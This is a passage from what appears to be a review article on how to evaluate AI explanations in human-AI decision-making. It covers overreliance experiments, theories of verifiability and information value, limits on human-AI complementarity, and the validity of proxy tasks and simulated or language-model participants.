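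The routes clearly reduced overreliance in hard mazes (50 by 50 squares) but not in easy (10 by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). If the published estimates are log odds, as their size suggests, the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a hard maze were nearly six times as high without the route. Accuracy in hard mazes also rose. But the estimate for easy mazes is so imprecise that, by a rough calculation, its difference from the estimate for hard mazes could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that explanations helped with hard mazes than that difficulty was the reason.

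The other experiments varied the costs and benefits more directly:

- **Written routes.** Another 170 people got the route as a list of turns, such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the drawn route, and no fewer than people who saw no route at all.
- **Obvious mistakes.** For 15 people, the route turned blue after crossing a wall. None of them accepted a wrong exit.
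- **Higher pay.** When 114 people could earn 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent, they accepted fewer wrong exits, both with and without drawn routes.
- **Giving up pay.** In the last experiment, 76 people could give up part of their reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for drawn routes than for written ones.

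The comparison of drawn and written routes is the strongest evidence for the effort account, because both contain the same information. The blue routes are less informative about real systems, because an AI that could mark where its reasoning failed could usually correct the answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same idea to explain earlier failures. They suggest that in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, judging whether a review was positive was too easy for explanations to save effort, and the explanations of LSAT answers took too much effort to follow. They also argue that in the nutrition experiments, checking a list of ingredients was about as much work as judging the meal.

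### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations produce complementary performance only when they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to verify. Mazes are unusual in allowing such a check, because a correct route proves that the exit is right. But a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the exit is wrong, because a valid route may still exist.

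Explanations of the same form can differ in whether they let the reader verify the AI's answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that says so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check whether the rest of the review is negative. Fok and Weld also doubt that, for a single decision, it matters much whether an explanation reflects how the AI actually reached its answer. A route through a maze is just as useful if the AI guessed the exit and worked out the route afterwards.

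Researchers sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies and judged that five allowed verification. In all five, people and the AI together outperformed either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, the team also outperformed both when people saw recommendations and confidence scores without explanations.

This perfect match is less convincing because Fok and Weld judged verifiability when the results were already available. Some of their judgements are also debatable. They say the ingredient lists in the nutrition experiments don't let people verify the AI's answer, though a list could reveal that the AI had mistaken apples for avocado. They say the same of written arguments about LSAT questions, yet students who later saw ChatGPT-5's arguments on such questions scored well above the AI. A fairer test would have independent judges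 rate the verifiability of the explanations before anyone ran the experiment.

Fok and Weld's theory anticipated some later results, such as the benefit of heatmaps that let factory inspectors check for a defect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people relied less on the AI when they saw relevant passages from a document, and more when they saw a language model's verdict on the same document. In an experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when a wrong explanation contradicted itself.

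For many important decisions, people can't verify the AI's answer. Nobody can confirm from a defendant's file that the defendant will reoffend, because that also depends on events that haven't happened yet. Fok and Weld argue that in such cases it is unfair to the decision-maker to count every accepted mistake as overreliance. Someone who is right 60% of the time is wise to follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare cases when the AI is wrong.

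### The information an explanation could add

Even effortless reading would not help if an explanation contained nothing that people could use. Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure this by imagining an ideal decision-maker, who knows how often each outcome follows each piece of evidence and always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Let R(V) be the average score that this ideal decision-maker would get after seeing evidence V. Four versions are useful here:

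- R(∅) is the score from knowing only how common each outcome is.
- R(D) is the score from also seeing the decisions that people make without the explanation.
- R(D, Z) is the score from seeing those decisions and the explanation, Z.
- R(X) is the score from seeing everything in the case itself, X.

The difference R(X) − R(∅) shows how much anyone could gain by looking at individual cases. R(X) − R(D) is the part of the available information that people's decisions do not already reflect. The new information in the explanation itself is

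value of the explanation = R(D, Z) − R(D)

R(D) is the score an ideal reader of people's decisions would get, which can be higher than the people's own score. If people were wrong 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the ideal reader would reverse their answers and be right 70% of the time. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) applies the same subtraction to other evidence, such as an AI's predictions.

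New information has value only if it changes what someone should do. In the earlier biopsy example, a biopsy scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not ordering one scores 0.5. A doctor suspects disease in 50 of 100 patients. The table shows how many patients have it when an explanation highlights part of the scan and when it doesn't. The numbers are invented, and each column describes a different explanation method.

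| Doctor suspects disease | Part of scan highlighted | Diseased, method A | Diseased, method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Yes | No | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| No | Yes | 6 of 15 | 8 of 10 |
| No | No | 4 of 35 | 2 of 40 |

Without an explanation, the best policy is to order a biopsy whenever the doctor suspects disease. This finds 40 cases and scores 0.5 for each of the other 50 patients, so

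R(D) = (40 + 25) / 100 = 0.65

Method A changes the chance of disease in every row, but never moves it across 50%. The best action stays the same for every patient, so R(D, Z) is still 0.65 and the explanation has no value. With method B, 80% of the patients whom the doctor did not suspect but whose scans have a highlight are ill. They should now have a biopsy, which gives

R(D, Z) = (40 + 8 + 20) / 100 = 0.68

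Method B has a value of 0.03, all of it from those ten patients. The result also depends on the stakes. If not ordering a biopsy scored only 0.3, a 40% chance of disease would justify ordering one, and method A would then have a value of 0.015.

### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Most explanation methods compute their output from the case and the model's prediction. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that such an explanation is worthless to an ideal decision-maker who already has both. If Ŷ is the prediction and the explanation Z is a function of X and Ŷ, then

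P(outcome | X, Ŷ, Z) = P(outcome | X, Ŷ)

Someone who knows the model's input X and its prediction Ŷ could work out the explanation Z, so learning Z cannot change the probability of any outcome. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds no information for an ideal reader who sees everything the model saw.

Real people fall short of this ideal, which is why they gain from predictions and explanations. A doctor may overlook a shadow on a scan, or notice it without knowing how often such shadows mean disease. They may also judge the risk correctly and still choose the wrong action. An explanation can help only by making up for such shortcomings. In her blog post about the work, *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman distinguishes two ways an explanation can do this. It can inform people directly, for example by giving the probability that a prediction is correct. It can also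 help them get more information from the case by letting them compare the model's use of the evidence with their own.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend calculating R(X) − R(∅) and R(X) − R(D) before testing an explanation on people. If either difference is small, the experiment will probably find little benefit from any explanation.

### Two earlier experiments re-analysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and to Bansal and colleagues' experiment on positive and negative reviews. Few reviews are alike, so a reader who had seen the answer to each one would appear to know everything. To avoid this, the researchers grouped similar reviews, so their estimates depend partly on the grouping.

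People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their decisions reflected only about a fifth of the available information. Highlighted words and similar examples supplied 26% to 39% of the information those decisions had missed. Compared with showing only the AI's prediction, highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and examples by 8.

For positive and negative reviews, all the explanations except the one-sided ones for book reviews offered almost no information beyond people's own decisions. Measured effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their method would have predicted this failure.

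The deception result is harder to attribute to information in the highlights, because highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about a review, but they may have made the AI look more convincing, and it was right 87% of the time in that experiment. By the acceptance formula, accepting ten percentage points more of its advice, regardless of whether the advice was right, would raise people's accuracy by 7.4 points. Most of the apparent benefit of the real highlights could therefore come from persuasion. The re-analysis also covers only two experiments, one with a gain and one without, so it cannot show how well the measure predicts results in general.

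### Limits on what a person and an AI can achieve together

Other theorists have asked when complementary performance is possible. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a person who combines the AI's advice perfectly with their own knowledge never does worse with the advice than without it. The gain shrinks as the AI's information overlaps more with the person's, and as the person becomes more expert.

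Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine two partners' answers using only each partner's confidence. They assume that each partner's evidence is normally distributed around a value set by the true answer, and that confidence reflects the strength of the evidence. They conclude that no such rule can outperform both partners if the correlation between the partners' mistakes is above a threshold. For two equally accurate partners who do little better than chance, the threshold is roughly their accuracy.

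This bound appears to rule out too much. Suppose the noise in the two partners' evidence is jointly normal with correlation r. For equally good partners, adding up the evidence multiplies their ability to tell the two outcomes apart by

√(2 / (1 + r))

which exceeds 1 whenever r is below 1. If each partner is right 55% of the time and r is 0.8, their mistakes have a correlation of about 0.59. That is above the threshold of 0.55, yet together they can be right 55.3% of the time.

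In 4,000 pairings of people with AI models on an image-labelling task, Guo, Wu and Yiu found an average gain of 4.2% for pairs below the threshold and 0.3% for pairs above it. The practical warning still holds, because a gain of 0.3% is hardly worth having. Their theory leaves out discussion that leads to an answer neither partner had given, so an explanation that prompts such an answer could do better.

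Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves a stronger impossibility result, but against a stricter standard, which requires the team to do better than whichever partner is closer to the truth on each case. Choosing between the two answers can match this standard but never beat it. A compromise between them can beat it for numerical estimates. If a person values a house at $300,000, the AI says $400,000 and the true price is $340,000, their average is off by $10,000, while the closer estimate is off by $40,000. Compromise cannot beat the standard for a yes-or-no diagnosis. If the person gives the true diagnosis a probability of 60% and the AI gives it 80%, any probability between them is less accurate than 80%.

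None of this rules out complementary performance as most experiments define it, where the team only has to beat each partner's overall score. Ferrario summarises results by Donahue and colleagues (2022), who assume that the team's error rate on each type of case falls between the two partners' rates. Under that assumption, the team cannot beat both partners overall if one partner is at least as good on every type of case, or if each partner's error rate is the same for all types. An explanation can contribute by helping people recognise which cases they judge better than the AI.

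### Where effort and information lead to different predictions

The effort and information accounts both predict that explanations will add little when people judge whether a review is positive. According to the effort account, this is because reading the review is as easy as checking the explanation. According to the information account, it is because the explanation contains nothing people haven't already learned from the review. Higher pay could distinguish the two accounts, since it should make people use explanations they had skipped to save effort but cannot make those explanations more informative. Bansal and colleagues paid bonuses for outscoring the AI on reviews, and explanations still did not help. This slightly favours the information account, though the bonuses were small.

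The maze experiments support the effort account. An ideal decision-maker could solve the maze without help and would gain nothing from either kind of route, but people made fewer mistakes when the route was drawn. Effort, or something like it, must also play a part when a team does worse than its better partner, as teams did on average in both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues. The better partner's answers were available, so people had the information to match them but used it badly, perhaps because they did not know which partner was better.

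Guo, Ustun and Hullman explicitly reject Fok and Weld's claim that a useful explanation must let people verify the answer. A note that an AI is unreliable doesn't help a doctor verify its answer, but it can prompt the doctor to rely on what they know about the patient. The two groups disagree partly because Fok and Weld ask what lets a person catch a particular mistake, while Guo, Ustun and Hullman count anything that improves decisions on average as useful.

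The accounts also differ on what forcing people to pay attention to explanations would do. If people are simply skipping explanations, forcing should help with any explanation they can understand. If the explanation contains nothing new, forcing might make people think harder about the case, but the explanation would add nothing to that. An experiment could test this by showing informative or random highlights, with and without a forcing design. None of the studies described here varied both.

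The two accounts give different reasons why results on proxy tasks do not match results on decision tasks. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos regard forward simulation as a strong form of cognitive forcing, so they expect it to make explanations look more useful than they are in ordinary decisions. On this view, an interface that made decision-makers attend to explanations as closely would bring the two results closer together. On the information account, an explanation can reveal a lot about what the AI will say but nothing about whether it is right, and closer attention would not change that.

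## What simplified human studies can and cannot establish

Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a simplified task should keep the essence of the real one. Forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output, seems to fail this condition for AI-assisted decisions. In the apartment experiments, the presentation that made a model easiest to predict did little to change the prices people set. Researchers disagree about how much of human-grounded evaluation to keep in light of such results.

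### Three views of proxy tasks

The strictest view is that researchers should drop proxy tasks and ratings and judge explanations for decision support only by the decisions people make with them. Buçinca and colleagues come close to this view when they warn that both proxy tasks and ratings can mislead. Moshkovitz and colleagues would drop ratings, and want studies with people to measure performance on a concrete task instead of whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying.

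Professionals are scarce, and the typical benefit of an explanation is too small to detect without thousands of participants, so nobody can test 20 candidate methods that way. A simpler test is a useful substitute only if it measures the same ability. Asking participants to predict the AI's answer does not, because people who decide with an AI's advice can already see its answer and need to judge whether it is right.

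Chen and Talwalkar take a more moderate view. They would use cheap, noisy tests to narrow down the candidate explanations and then run a study with real users. Liao and colleagues also accept simplified tasks, but want each task to test what the explanation's users need from it. They argue that an explanation for decision support should reveal when the AI is likely to be wrong, which forward simulation does not measure. They suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain.

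Screening can discard the best method, and nobody will notice because that method never reaches the real test. If a proxy is unrelated to how well people decide and keeps three methods out of ten, it discards the best one 70% of the time. But the current way of choosing methods may be no better. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 53% chose a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47% partly because it was popular.

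Other researchers defend forward simulation outright. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin and colleagues, who ran the saliency-map experiments with leaves and foxes, define an explanation's usefulness by how well people learn to predict the model:

usefulness = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

Asking people to predict what a model will do is a fair test when prediction is part of their job. The driver of a self-driving car, for example, has to anticipate when it will fail. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) reports that explanations on a real car helped the driver predict its behaviour and adjust their own. An auditor checking how a lending model treats certain applicants has a similar need.

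Even these users must also recognise when the behaviour they predict is wrong. In the apartment experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients were, if anything, less likely to correct its inflated price. Being able to predict the model may still be necessary for these users, even if it isn't enough. People using AI for decision support don't always need this ability, although *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* argues that they do. For example, a route drawn through a maze lets a person check one exit without showing them which exit the AI will choose next. Failing a simulation test therefore counts against an explanation meant to teach people about the model, but not against one that lets them check an answer.

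### What changes when a study is simplified

A simplified study can differ from the real decision in its task, measure, users, stakes and data. The evidence that each difference matters varies a lot in quality.

The apartment experiments give better evidence about the effect of the task than the nutrition experiments, because the same people did both tasks, though always in the same order. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to predict or decide, with the same cases and explanations for both groups.

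The evidence about the choice of measure is stronger. In the document-matching experiment, ratings and scores came from the same people, so differences between groups of participants cannot explain why the two did not match. Changing the score can also change which explanation method ranks first, as it did for LIME in the second fraud study.

The circuit-board task comes closest to a clean comparison between expert and lay users. In it, heatmaps helped online workers almost as much as factory workers. That is reassuring for one visual task, but it doesn't show whether experts and laypeople would rank several kinds of explanation in the same order.

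Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, so stakes affect how people treat advice. But a 50-cent bonus is a poor model of responsibility for a patient. The fraud analysts and the intensive-care doctors made decisions without real consequences, so those studies do not show how explanations affect decisions when a mistake would hurt someone.

The data matter at least arithmetically, as the break-even calculation for the nutrition experiments showed. It is harder to tell whether the data also change how people behave, because the two fraud studies differed in more than their fraud rates. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign participants to different fraud rates or AI error rates.

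### Training a model to take the participant's place

Researchers can build a better proxy by designing it with someone who knows the job. Chen and Talwalkar's group designed its document-matching task with Nihar Shah, an expert on peer review. Chen and Talwalkar say they plan to test their highlighting tool in more realistic peer-review settings. Expert advice makes the proxy more plausible, but it remains unvalidated until someone runs such tests.

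*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* introduced a different approach, simulated evaluations (SimEvals). For each case, the researcher records exactly what a participant would see, including the explanation, and the right answer to the participant's question. The researcher then trains a machine-learning model on some of these cases and tests it on the rest, repeating this for each kind of explanation. If the model does well with one kind, that explanation contains information a person could use.

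Chen, Johnson and colleagues compared SimEvals with people in three tasks. In forward simulation, SimEvals ranked LIME first, Anchor second and no explanation last, the same order as in the student data from Hase and Bansal. The other two comparisons used online workers, 20 per condition. In one, workers judged whether a model's training data contained a particular fault, and both they and SimEvals did best with SHAP and GAM (an explanation built from one curve per feature).

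In the third task, workers judged whether raising one feature would raise the model's output. The table shows accuracy for people and for SimEvals with different numbers of training cases.

| Shown | SimEval, 4 cases | SimEval, 16 cases | SimEval, 1,000 cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 92.9% | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 56.3% | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 56.0% | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
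| No explanation | 52.1% | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

SimEvals correctly picked out LIME, but the order of the other three means little. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). For k methods, with d the difference between a method's two ranks, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (k·(k² − 1))

The rank correlation (ρ) between SimEvals and human results is 1.0 with 16 training cases but only 0.2 with 4 or 1,000, because nearly tied results switch ranks. Chen, Johnson and colleagues themselves warn that small differences in SimEvals results may not carry over to people.

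All three tasks were about the model, so they provide little evidence about how well people decide with explanations. SimEvals can show that an explanation lacks useful information, but not that it will cause overreliance, because a trained model can learn to ignore a persuasive but uninformative explanation that may mislead a person.

### SimEvals on the fraud data

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on a real decision, using payments from the second study of fraud analysts. They trained each SimEval on 1,000 payments and tested it on another 500. The table gives percent dollar regret, the measure of lost revenue used in the analysts' study, so lower is better.

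| Shown | Fraud model alone | SimEval | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Score only | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |

Neither the SimEvals nor the analysts did significantly better with any explanation than with the score alone. Martin and colleagues count this as initial evidence for SimEvals, but both tests were too small to detect a moderate difference, so both would probably have found no significant difference even if a moderate one existed.

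LIME came last for both, probably because the payments in its condition were harder, so this match may not be a more specific success. Each condition used different payments, and the fraud model, which had no explanations, ranks the four sets of payments in the same order as the SimEvals.

Martin and colleagues also tested whether SimEvals could predict which payments the analysts would call fraudulent. The SimEvals predicted this better than chance, but no better than the fraud model's own score did.

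SimEvals may be more useful for checking whether a new design leaves out something people need. Martin and colleagues removed the payment's 112 features, leaving only the score and the six-feature explanation. The SimEval's losses barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.1% to 7.2%) but rose from 10.3% to 15.2% with LIME. An analyst using LIME would probably need the removed features too.

Later researchers have tried to make simulations of users more like people. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) suggests adjusting the simulated users with data from a small pilot study. *CoAX* (2026) models the reasoning strategies people use. Its virtual participants' scores had a correlation of 0.988 with real people's, but the task was again forward simulation.

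### Language models as stand-in participants

Language models are even easier to use because they need no training on the task. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a user study of causal and counterfactual explanations with seven language models as participants, and they reproduced most of the original study's conclusions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*. They had GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people identify iris flowers with LIME, similar examples or no explanation, and rate what they saw. GPT-4o's ratings of LIME and the examples differed significantly on all five scales, while people's ratings did not differ significantly on any. Explanations significantly affected people's accuracy but not GPT-4o's. Because every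 explanation supported the right species, the study could not test whether the models would accept bad advice as often as people do.

Those models are now old, but a more capable model can be a worse stand-in for a person who needs help. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, researchers had 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, repeat five human studies. On average, the models' rankings of the conditions correlated with people's at 0.65. One study tested decisions with AI advice, on personal data and on short biographies. The models were so accurate on the biographies without help that explanations could do little to improve their answers, and the researchers left that half out of the main comparison.

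The same paper gives a condition under which a stand-in must rank two explanations correctly. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be people's average scores with each explanation, and ε₁ and ε₂ the stand-in's errors in estimating them. The ranking is right if

|ε₁ − ε₂| < |μ₁ − μ₂|

A stand-in can therefore be much more accurate than the people it represents and still rank explanations well, as long as its accuracy is off by the same amount for each. But Haag's average effect is only about one percentage point of accuracy. To be sure of ranking an explanation with that effect above no explanation, the stand-in's errors with and without the explanation must differ by less than a point.

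The models tested in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) were far less precise than this. Wang and Hu compared them with a study of how often people rely on an AI after reading only the start of its answer, in subjects from mathematics to law. The model that came closest to people's rates was off by an average of 8.3 percentage points on the differences between subjects. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points, and repeating the study with new people would have given about 3.5. The task involved no explanations, and the models were open ones well behind the best available. Still, few other studies of stand-ins compare their errors with the error from running the human study again.

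*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found a similar problem in general studies of behaviour. Where people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one.

Language models also have a particular weakness in forward simulation, because they can predict some of a classifier's mistakes without seeing an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers on sets of items where the classifier was right half the time. Always giving the true answer would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task and the category names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

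Adding explanations changed the predictions only slightly, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For the category "dentist", one method listed words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against that category. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods scored 71.2%.

Hiding the category names created another problem, because the best "explanation" was one that just revealed which name belonged to which hidden label. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and testing more of the classifier's mistakes.

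### Decision tasks with missing information

An experiment that replaces a proxy with a decision task can still be unsound. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one. Participants need to know the options, how the researchers will score their choices, and enough about the odds of the possible outcomes.

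Take a simplified version of their example, in which an AI predicts whether a flight will be late and a person decides whether to book it. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If b is the share of flights that are late, then when the AI predicts a delay

P(late) = 0.8·b / (0.8·b + 0.2·(1 − b))

If half of all flights are late, a flight with a warning has an 80% chance of being late, and the person should not book. If one flight in ten is late, the chance is 31%, and the person should book despite the warning. A participant who doesn't know what share of flights are late cannot tell which choice is better. If they book and the flight is late, the researcher records a failure to follow good advice, though booking may have been the best choice given the odds.

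Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of these gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In at least 25, the researchers paid people by one rule and judged them by another, such as paying a flat fee and then scoring accuracy.

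This criticism doesn't invalidate randomised comparisons. If people decide more accurately with an explanation than without it, the explanation caused the improvement whether or not they knew the odds. But the researcher can't conclude that people in either group reasoned badly. The same reasoning supports Fok and Weld's objection to counting it as overreliance every time someone accepts a mistaken AI recommendation.

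Doctors and fraud analysts often don't know the exact odds, but Hullman and colleagues argue that this doesn't make a vague experiment more realistic. People at work have their own goals and beliefs, which such an experiment does not recreate. Its participants just guess what the researchers want, and their guesses differ. Hullman and colleagues add that even with a well-specified task, applying the results to the real world "will always be a leap of faith".

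### How to validate a proxy

In a July 2026 position paper, Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers treat mathematical guarantees, computed scores and studies with people as separate activities. They propose treating a property such as stability as a hypothesis about a particular task, and using it as a proxy only after showing that it tracks how well people perform that task. Researchers could hold forward simulation and ratings to the same standard.

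One successful check would not be enough. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. One speaker, Nava Tintarev, noted that researchers have replicated few studies of explanations. Drawing on replications with systems that make recommendations to groups, Tintarev named several study design choices that need attention, including the baseline, task difficulty, and whether each person sees one version or several.

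A researcher could validate forward simulation for one decision by randomly assigning each person to one explanation or none, and to one task, either predicting the AI or deciding with its advice. Both tasks would use the same cases and the same AI. Everyone would know how often the AI errs and how their answers affect their pay. At the end, people who saw an explanation would rate it, so the experiment could test ratings too. Guo and colleagues suggest first running a pilot without explanations to see what information people are missing.

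Suppose six explanations finish in this order. The results are invented.

| Explanation | Rank when predicting | Rank when deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 1 | 2 |
| Similar examples | 2 | 1 |
| Highlighted words | 3 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals | 4 | 5 |
| Written reasons | 5 | 4 |
| Random highlights | 6 | 6 |

Here Σd² is 4, so ρ is 0.89, and the proxy looks good. But a researcher who had tested only rules and similar examples would have seen opposite results on the two tasks, and might have concluded that the proxy was useless. The two tasks give the same order for 13 of the 15 possible pairs, so a single pair, like the one in the nutrition experiments, is weak evidence for or against the proxy.

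Adding participants cannot solve this problem, because when a study compares only two methods, the proxy's ranking can only match or reverse their ranking by decision quality. The next table shows how likely an unrelated proxy is to match by chance.

| Methods compared | Chance of a perfect match by luck | Lowest ρ that luck reaches less than 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 17% | None |
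| 4 | 4.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.14% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.002% | 0.64 |

Three of the five studies in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* had only three conditions. In one of them, the model Qwen3.5 122B matched people's ranking perfectly (ρ = 1), but the interval around that estimate ran from −1 to 1.

Results from six methods leave a lot of uncertainty about how well the proxy would rank another one. If the six are a fair sample of the methods researchers might want to screen, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.99. With 20 methods and the same ρ, the range would be about 0.7 to 0.96. The random highlights also inflate the correlation, because almost any test would rank them last. Without them, ρ falls to 0.80, and a random ranking would do at least as well 6.7% of the time.

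The number of people matters too, because noise in the averages can change how the methods rank. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the methods' true averages have a standard deviation of 3. With 100 people in each group, or 1,400 in all (fewer than Bansal and colleagues recruited), a perfect proxy would show a correlation of about 0.9. If the true averages had a standard deviation of only one point, the same experiment would show a correlation of about 0.5 for a perfect proxy, and reaching 0.9 would take 12,600 people.

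Haag's results suggest that differences this small are common. When differences are this small, choosing the wrong explanation does little harm, and a proxy has little to predict. Researchers would learn more by validating proxies on decisions like those made in circuit board inspection, where an explanation has already made a clear difference.
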